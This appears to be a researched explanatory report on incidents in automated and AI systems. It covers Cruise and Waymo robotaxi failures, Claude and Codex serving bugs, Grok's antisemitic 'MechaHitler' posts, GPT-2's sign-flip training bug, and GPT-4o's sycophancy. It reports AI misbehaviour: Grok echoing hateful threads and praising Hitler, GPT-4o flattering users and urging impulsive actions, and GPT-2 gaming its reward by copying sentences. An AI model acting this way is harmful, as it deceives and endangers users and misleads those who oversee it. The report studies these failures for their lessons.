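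At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman crossing ahead of them against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver later fled. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

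Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided this impact either. The woman landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her, and drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to hazards they expect. But a computer can respond faster than a person, and the car had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan. Its predictions for the two were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for a possible collision or its aftermath.

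The annex also claims that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This seems to conflict with Exponent's own figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and by Exponent's calculation, braking that began 0.78 seconds before impact would have stopped the car in time. A car that began to brake within two seconds of the first collision would therefore have missed her. The redacted passages may contain an explanation. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) criticised the heavy redaction and said Exponent was known for working with defendants.

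#### Why the car moved again

The car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting the woman. It stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward at up to 7.7 mph for about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions, because a car stopped in a live traffic lane is a hazard. Engineers want the car to reach a safer state, such as being parked at the side of the road, which they call a minimal risk condition. The software chose its response according to what the car had hit and on which side. After a frontal collision with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop. After a side collision, which the software ranked as less severe, it was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop. Pulling over would have been reasonable if a cyclist had brushed the side of the car and fallen clear, but any movement is harmful when a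 person is under the car.

Cruise's collision software treated everything that was not a motor vehicle as a person, so a wrong label could not have caused this mistake. In that respect it was safer than Uber's. But it calculated the point of impact from tracking data recorded just before the collision. By then the woman was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors that the software relied on could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software registered a side collision.

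Although the car had misjudged the collision, it apparently would have stayed where it was without a second small error. It was already in the outermost lane, where the rule required it to stop. But the digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for a better place to stop.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the system briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped only because her body was resisting its motion and one rear wheel began to turn out of step with the others. A monitor for mechanical faults detected the mismatch and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after first hitting her. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known that there had been an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without checking.

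Remote staff did not help during those nine seconds. Cruise had contractors in Arizona who monitored its cars and received the first report of any accident. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one contractor saw the woman thrown onto the car and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and according to Fortune (2024), it is unresolved what the remote team saw that evening.

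### What Cruise told the regulators

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident, and the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. Within minutes Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the Cruise car dragged her. Cruise's leaders spent the night correcting the story. At 12:16 am the communications team drafted a note for reporters stating that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, which the team believed at the time.

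The information that would have corrected the note reached staff slowly. A contractor at the scene had taken more than 100 photos and videos, some showing a trail of blood along the car's path, and they were in Cruise's database by 2:23 am. The full 45-second video from the car was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system notified staff only after it had processed all of the car's data, so the link to the video didn't go out until 6:28 am. An engineer had by then worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and had posted this to colleagues at 3:45 am.

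By the time Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some of those who gave the briefings. They planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". They expected the officials to ask questions, and nobody at Cruise pointed out that the car had pulled over or dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel concluded that in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. The city's transport, police and fire departments saw it without trouble and discussed the dragging fully with Cruise.

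The plan failed without any obvious sign. An official who had seen a frozen or blurred clip would have had no reason to ask about something that did not appear in it, and Cruise's staff would have had no way to tell this lack of questions from satisfaction. One spoken sentence would have been enough to tell officials what the clip had not shown. Cruise did send the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, within hours of their meeting. But it never showed the video to the media, and it did not correct its public account even after its leaders knew the facts.

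The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's summary of the order, this was partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging in the meeting on the morning after the accident. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, and found no evidence that Cruise's employees had deliberately misled regulators. However, its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, and a forensic search could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Press accounts are not a reliable substitute for the firm's report. The engineer Dan Luu read five and suspected that four were by people who had not read the report.

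The consequences were much larger than those of most traffic accidents. Cruise recalled its cars to change how they respond after a collision. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million for the omissions and had offered to pay $75,000 (Fortune, 2024). General Motors ended its funding of Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

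Cruise's leaders were right that the Nissan's driver caused the accident, and Quinn Emanuel agrees that it would not have happened otherwise. But they were wrong to treat the cause of the first collision as all that mattered, because regulators also needed to know how a driverless car behaves after it has hit someone. Cruise could fix the software with an update, but getting its permits back depended on regulators who no longer trusted the company's account of its own accidents.

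### A whole fleet at once: Waymo, December 2025

Many of Uber's cars shared one fault and many of Cruise's shared another, but each car could harm only the people near it, and the circumstances that triggered the faults were rare. On 20 December 2025, by contrast, a single event affected a large part of Waymo's San Francisco fleet at once. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended the service.

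Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, Waymo said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but acknowledged that the outage had caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. The 7,000 successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many cars got stuck and for how long.

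An invented example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose a company has 600 cars and 20 remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute. If each car sends one request an hour, 10 requests arrive every minute and the workers can answer 20, so almost no car has to wait. If each car instead sends a request every five minutes, 120 arrive every minute. Soon nearly the whole fleet is in the queue, and a car stands in the street for about half an hour to get a one-minute answer. Planners who size the remote team for ordinary days assume that cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once.

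Stanford CIS noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for remote staff who handle each car separately. A confirmation request, like Cruise's rule of pulling over, is a sensible precaution for one car at one junction, but when hundreds of cars stop to wait, they block the road.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the software in the cars did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". His distinction is useful but leaves out the role of design. Waymo's engineers had decided when a car should send a request and what it should do while waiting, which determined how much work the operations staff faced. In the Reuters article *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi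 readiness during crises* (2025), Waymo said it had set up the confirmation process early in its deployment and was now adjusting it to its current scale. The power cut triggered the incident by exposing a latent condition in this process that had grown with the fleet.

During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. On 5 January 2026, Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was rolling out a fleet-wide update to give cars more information about regional power cuts. The update should help cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and send fewer requests.

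That update means cars need less remote help in a power cut, but other emergencies can make that help unavailable. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile phone networks also went down in San Francisco that weekend, and said hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block the roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. A car without a connection cannot get a confirmation however many people are on duty, so it needs a safe way to leave the road without one. Koopman and another robotics expert, Missy Cummings, told Reuters that robotaxi companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to ensure they can cope with large-scale failures.

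## Claude, August to September 2025: three faults in the servers that run a model

A slight decline in the quality of a language model's answers is much harder to notice than a stopped robotaxi. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had become worse, and Anthropic took more than a month to find the causes.

The models had not changed. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and a fault in the hardware or software between that file and the user can spoil an answer even when the file is intact. When a message arrives, a program called a load balancer chooses which server will handle it. Engineers set up groups of servers for different jobs, such as reading very long texts. The model is too big for one chip, so each copy runs on tens of chips or more, and Anthropic uses three kinds: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs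 and Google's TPUs. A compiler translates the model's arithmetic into instructions for the particular chip. The arithmetic yields a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word, and other software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. The process repeats for each token of the answer.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped for about a week.

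| Fault | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August until a fix that began on 4 September |
| Improbable tokens became likely | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| The most probable token dropped out | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September |
| | Possibly Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August to 12 September |
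| | Possibly Sonnet 4 | Not established |

### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic was preparing to let Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens at once and had configured separate servers for this. On 5 August a routing error began sending some short requests to those servers, where they got worse answers. The post-mortem does not explain why these servers did badly on short requests. The error affected about 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4.

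On 29 August engineers made a routine change to the load balancing. The change itself was sound, but it sent many more short requests to the long-text servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, twenty times the original share.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, it would probably get the follow-up messages too. This is common practice because the server can reuse its earlier work on the conversation. Here it meant that a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there and get one poor answer after another, while a colleague with the same subscription noticed nothing. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached the same model through other companies' cloud services were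 hardly affected. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

### Thai greetings in English answers

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. A setting meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with a Thai greeting in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

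Anthropic found part of the problem quickly. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted an early notice in which the company attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 to "a rollout of our inference stack", the software that runs the model. It reversed the rollout for that model early on 28 August. The dates match those of the corrupted output, so this was presumably the same fault. If so, Sonnet 4 ran with it for five days after engineers had removed it from Opus 4.1.

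### A repair that exposed a compiler bug

The last of the three faults goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token if the temperature was zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable one.

The cause was a mismatch in rounding. Claude computes probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the part of the chip involved works in 32 bits, so the compiler converts some steps to 32 bits to save time and leaves others in 16. An example with invented numbers shows how this can make a token disappear. Near 0.41, 16-bit values are about 0.002 apart. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.4127, a 32-bit step keeps that value, but a 16-bit step rounds it to 0.4121. Software that looks for tokens with a probability of at least 0.4127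 then finds none and drops the most likely one. The Patriot's computer made a similar error when it combined an accurate and an inaccurate version of the same clock.

Engineers added a workaround in December. By August 2025 they had traced the mismatch to a normal compiler setting, and they rewrote the code that chooses tokens to prevent the mismatch. They believed this fixed the root cause, so they removed the workaround.

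The workaround had also been hiding a second problem. The code used a fast method called "approximate top-k" to find the most probable tokens. It is supposed to err only on the least probable tokens it returns, where a mistake hardly matters. Because of a compiler bug, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The bug also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and switching on debugging tools could make it disappear.

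Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code there on 4 September. User reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, so engineers withdrew the code there on 12 September. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there anyway. While investigating, they also found that the exact method, once far too slow, was no longer much slower than the approximate one, and switched to it. A workaround and a shortcut had both stayed in the code after the reasons for them had gone. In Reason's terms, the compiler bug was a latent condition that a well-meant repair triggered.

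### Why it took weeks to notice

All three faults were silent failures, like the one in Cloudflare's old proxy, so Anthropic had to detect them from the quality of the answers.

Anthropic tests quality with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and these did not detect the faults. Rough arithmetic suggests why. Assume that a misrouted request fails 20 percentage points more often than a normal one. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the average score drops by 0.16 points. On a test of 500 problems, where the model normally solves 70 percent, chance alone moves the score by about two points from one run to the next. Even in the worst hour of 31 August, the drop would have been 3.2 points, which a single run could easily miss. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server would not be affected by routing errors.

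Anthropic also points out that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a syntax error can usually correct it when the program fails to run, so the benchmark records a success. The user also gets a working program, but waits longer for it.

Anthropic already used staged rollouts, but its measurements were too noisy to reveal the harm in the first group of users.

The remaining evidence was users' complaints, which were confusing because three faults on different hardware produced different symptoms at different rates. At first the reports looked like the complaints that every model attracts, which Willison noted often prove unfounded. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's privacy rules protect customers, but they also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access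 to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse to save computing power. The company denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and the faults it documented explain the symptoms without any such policy.

On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running report on its status page, listed two faults as resolved before either was fully fixed. Three days later the company added that the second had also affected Opus 3, which was still running the faulty code on 9 September. According to the post-mortem, the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September.

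### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic developed new evaluations that it says more reliably distinguish working versions of the serving software from broken ones. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, the change most likely to catch another routing error. It also planned tools to help engineers investigate feedback while protecting users' privacy, and asked people to keep reporting bad answers.

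Anthropic now tests the output for unexpected characters before each release. This test would catch Thai in an English answer but not the syntax errors that the same configuration produced in code, because those consist of ordinary characters. Anthropic published no figures on how small a loss of quality its new evaluations can detect.

Noise also limits continuous testing. At 50 problems a day, one day's score is uncertain by about 7 points, and it takes a month of results to reduce that to just over one point. A user who hits the fault every day will notice it sooner. Outsiders run trackers of this sort too. In *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a forum discussion, the user qwesr123 pointed to one that showed a statistically significant drop of about 4 percent for Claude Code over a month.

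### OpenAI looks for a large fault and finds small ones

Six weeks after Anthropic's post-mortem, OpenAI published a similar investigation of its own coding agent, Codex, which users said had got worse since September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but it does describe a bug much like Anthropic's corrupted output. To keep answers in a required format, Codex sometimes restricts which tokens the model may choose. An error in this step made some answers switch language mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. OpenAI also tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and removed those machines.

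OpenAI took a different approach to detection, training statistical models to predict how many users stayed from hour to hour based on the hardware, software version, time of day and other details of their requests. The results gave some support to the suspicion about the old machines. A new feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that produced it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. To reduce the number of possible causes, they removed over 60 optional settings and moved all employees to the version customers used.

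Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traces a fault that OpenAI shipped on 1 October 2025 and missed in the findings it published a month later. A security measure changed the settings that Codex passed to the programs it launched, which made those programs fall back to another way of working for some users. There was no obvious error message, and the fault appeared only in the released version. Fitch reported it on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day. This is Fitch's own account, but he links to the public records of the code changes.

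### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Seven months after the first post-mortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) again traced weeks of complaints to three overlapping changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users saw very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on.

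On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company explained the change to users in the product. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

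The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with every message, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Engineers wanted to drop old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, to make the restart cheaper. The code instead dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session. As the agent lost more and more of that record, it repeated itself and made odd choices. The constant deletions also prevented effective use of the cache, a stored copy of earlier text that makes follow-up requests cheaper. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances so fast.

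The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's daily use. Two unrelated experiments hid it in most of the sessions that Anthropic's engineers ran, much as the December workaround had hidden the compiler bug. The engineers needed more than a week to find the cause once they were looking.

On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user writes to it. The line told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and, as a rule, at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers then removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. They removed the line after four days.

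Anthropic says the software that runs its models was unaffected this time, so the faults of 2025 did not recur. The new faults were in the program around the model, where the company's promise to test its production servers continuously could not have prevented them. They were again hard to notice because several changes overlapped, the evaluations missed the faults, and the complaints looked like noise. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to gradually release changes that might lower quality. More of its staff will also use the public version, a measure OpenAI had adopted six months earlier.

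The post-mortem may not explain everything. Three weeks before it appeared, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, described in VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She dated the decline to updates in February, but the earliest change Anthropic lists is from 4 March. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic first told critics it had announced its changes in a public list of updates, and that many people suspected a shortage of computing power. Lower effort does save computing power, so the post-mortem does not settle whether a shortage played a part.

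### Other cases in 2026

The faults most similar to Anthropic's in 2025 occurred at the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Its GLM-5 models produced garbled text, repetitions and rare characters under heavy load, according to OpenClawEco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a second-hand summary. OpenAI admitted in July that some workflows with several agents had got worse after a product launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*, but the company did not blame the servers. There is no sign of a comparable account from Google.

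Status pages are a poor guide to this kind of trouble, because "degraded performance" there often means something else. On 27 November 2026 Anthropic used the phrase when more requests to its Fable 5.2 model were ending in errors, which monitoring software can count. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a fix six minutes after the first notice.

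## Grok and GPT-4o, 2025: small changes to instructions and rewards

The line about answer length that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt lowered the program's score on one test by 3 percent. Equally short additions can do far more damage. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly praised Adolf Hitler after a software update restored a few retired sentences to its instructions. Three months earlier, OpenAI had changed the score it used to train GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter its users.

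Engineers can remove a sentence from a system prompt in minutes. A training error is harder to undo because it changes the model itself, so the company has to train again or go back to an older version.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

People on the social network X ask Grok questions by tagging it in a post, and it answers publicly, often in fewer than 450 characters. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an exchange on 8 July. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called the children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok answered that people with surnames like Steinberg, often Jewish, kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. A user asked which historical figure would be best at dealing with this, and Grok named Hitler. When someone asked why, it described the methods of the Holocaust and called them effective.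 It also embraced the name "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised on the night of 11 July and gave a technical explanation, much of which appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated some code "upstream" of the bot, which apparently means code that prepares what the model reads before it writes. The new version unexpectedly included a set of deprecated instructions, that is, instructions that xAI had retired but not deleted. They stayed in force for 16 hours, until the company disabled the bot. That would be 3 pm Pacific, or 6 pm on the US east coast, which matches the time at which Grok's account began to disown the posts.

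xAI ran *ablations* to find the sentences responsible, removing parts of the instructions and testing again, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code's prompt. xAI identified three lines. The first told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

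None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer might well have passed all three as advice on style. They would have produced friendly replies in a friendly thread, but xAI says that in a thread with hate speech they made Grok follow the earlier posts when it should have refused or answered responsibly, and reinforced whatever leanings users had already drawn out of it. The retired lines were a latent condition that the code update triggered.

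Grok's replies are also public posts. Once it had echoed an extremist remark, its reply stayed in the thread and the next person could build on it, as the question about historical figures did. Presumably the bot then read its own earlier reply as part of the context it was supposed to reflect. Anyone trying to provoke it could also see immediately what worked. Musk attributed Grok's behavior to its being too compliant and too eager to please.

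On 9 July xAI introduced a newer model, Grok 4, and the same material reappeared through its web searches. Grok 4 has no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" joke, according to an xAI explanation quoted by Willison (2025). When people asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the system prompt again, and one new line instructed Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok.

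xAI deleted the deprecated code and some of the posts, rebuilt the system around the bot and turned Grok's account back on as it published the explanation, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. Users could still talk to Grok on its private tab while the public account was frozen.

### The line xAI had added on purpose

A deliberate change from the same week complicates this account. Around the weekend of 4 July, xAI added instructions to Grok's published system prompt telling it to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, provided they were well substantiated. Czopek dates the change to the holiday weekend, while Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, dates it to Monday 7 July in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward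 tilt*. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday night, according to a Verge report cited in The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. The two possible causes therefore appeared within days of each other, and xAI withdrew both at about the same time.

The New York Times later tested the effect of the public prompt alone. Its reporters ran Grok outside X with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, and asked each version the same 41 political questions from a survey by NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. With a prompt from May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the prompt of 6 July it answered that the left had been associated with more violent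 incidents. A version xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

The prompt was imprecise even for its intended purpose. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that by 11 July the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social questions such as abortion.

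So the public instructions could change Grok's opinions. The experiment doesn't show that they could make it praise Hitler, because the survey questions didn't include trolls or a thread for Grok to imitate. The timing supports xAI's explanation. Czopek dates the Hitler posts to 8 July, after the deprecated lines had come back. On 15 July xAI restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers, and The Decoder, writing later, mentions no second outbreak. But by then xAI had also replaced the model, so this is a poor test of how the old model would have behaved with such a prompt.

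There is also evidence against xAI's explanation. *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) reports that the historian Angus Johnston called it "easily falsified". According to KnowTechie, his reason was that Grok started some of the hateful exchanges without provocation. Ha also lists posts about Hollywood's "Jewish executives" among those that followed soon after Musk announced an improved Grok on 4 July. The deprecated lines cannot have caused any that Grok wrote before 11 pm on 7 July. In the Steinberg exchange, the troll's post was cruel about dead children but, by Czopek's account, contained no antisemitism. Unless other people in the thread had introduced antisemitism, Grok did more than match someone's tone.

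Both changes probably contributed. One set of lines told Grok to say offensive things, the other told it to be engaging and to go along with the thread, and each may have been fairly harmless alone. xAI's ablations don't rule this out. If the engineers removed the three lines, kept the public prompt in place, and saw the behaviour stop, that would show the three lines were necessary, but not whether they would have been enough without the other change.

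xAI also stressed that the fault was independent of the language model underneath. That is true in the sense that nobody had retrained it. But what a model does when somebody tells it to be blunt and engaging depends on its training, and Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, pointed out to Czopek that Grok had learned partly from posts on X. An expert named Hall made a related point to NPR in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Language models do not precisely understand their system prompts, he said, because they are still predicting the next word. The only way to know what a sentence in a prompt will do is to try it, and to try it on the kind of input that will cause trouble.

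xAI had reason to be careful by July. In February an employee had added an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May someone made what the company called an "unauthorized modification", and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball. xAI then began publishing the prompt and promised that no employee would be able to change it without review. Those measures protect the prompt against a person who edits it. By xAI's account, the July lines came in through a code update instead, and they would have passed a review that looked only at edits to the published text.

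### A flipped sign

In 2019 a team at OpenAI got a sign wrong while training GPT-2 to write cheerfully. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the bug in one paragraph near the end, but the training method explains the bug's effect.

GPT-2 continued short passages from books. For each passage, paid workers called labellers saw four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers used about 5,000 of these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores any text by how much the labellers would like it. This score was the *reward signal*, which training pushes a model to raise. GPT-2 then wrote two million continuations, and after each batch the training made high-scoring text more likely.

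A model that pursues such a score without restraint soon finds nonsense that scores well. In one run without restraint, GPT-2 produced strings of words like "instantly easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2, so that training maximised

R = r − β × log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. If π is much larger than ρ, the logarithm is large and the total score drops. The constant β sets the strength of this penalty. The average of the logarithm over the output of the model in training is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

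Someone then introduced a bug while tidying up the code, which reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. They don't spell out the algebra, but it would make sense if all of R changed sign, including the penalty inside it, and the second reversal restored the penalty's original sign.

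| Case | What training maximises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | r − β × log(π/ρ) | Cheerful, natural text |
| Whole reward reversed | −r + β × log(π/ρ) | Incoherent text |
| Whole reward reversed, penalty reversed again | −r − β × log(π/ρ) | Natural text that people rate as badly as possible |

At its ideal end point, correct training multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(r/β). The bug changed this factor to e^(−r/β). If β is 1 and a continuation scores 2 points below average, correct training would make it about 7.4 times less likely relative to an average continuation, while the faulty training would make it more likely by the same factor.

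To keep out sexually explicit text, the instructions required labellers to treat it as strongly negative even if its mood was happy, so it received the lowest ratings. The reward model learned to score such text lowest, and the bug made the lowest score the goal. The language model quickly learned to write only explicit text, however innocent the opening. A check for garbled output would not have caught the problem.

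The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a remedy from car manufacturing. Any worker on Toyota's assembly lines can pull an "Andon cord" to stop production, and a similar mechanism would have let any labeller stop the training. The damage was apparently one wasted run of a research model.

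The same project had a subtler problem that didn't involve a bug in the code. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and forum posts. They told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but said nothing about copying, and the model learned to copy whole sentences, 98 percent of the time for news articles and 71 percent for forum posts. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones that people had written, by 84 to 16 percent for news and 96 to 4 for forum posts. The researchers disagreed. They thought the labellers favoured copied sentences because they were working fast and could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the article.

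Ziegler and colleagues concluded from this kind of result that it is "perilous" to have the same people train a model and then judge it. A good grade shows that the model has learned what those people reward, which may not be the right thing.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI ran into this problem on a much larger scale six years later. It released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

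OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT five times since its launch in May 2024. For each update, it trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, as with GPT-2. Here, though, the reward combines many signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. Engineers give each signal a weight. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them.

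An invented example shows how a modest weight on thumbs-ups can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If thumbs-ups count for 20 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64. If they count for 30 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64. Training repeats this comparison over many answers and pushes in the same direction each time, so a difference of 0.02 can change the model's personality.

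OpenAI believes that something like this happened, though not because of the buttons alone. The update also changed how the model used people's feedback, their saved history (ChatGPT's "memory") and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own, but the company thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, which is how xAI says it tested Grok's instructions. The thumbs signal probably contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

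#### The checks before release

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Safety tests | Aimed mostly at harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on sessions with in-house experts | Some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

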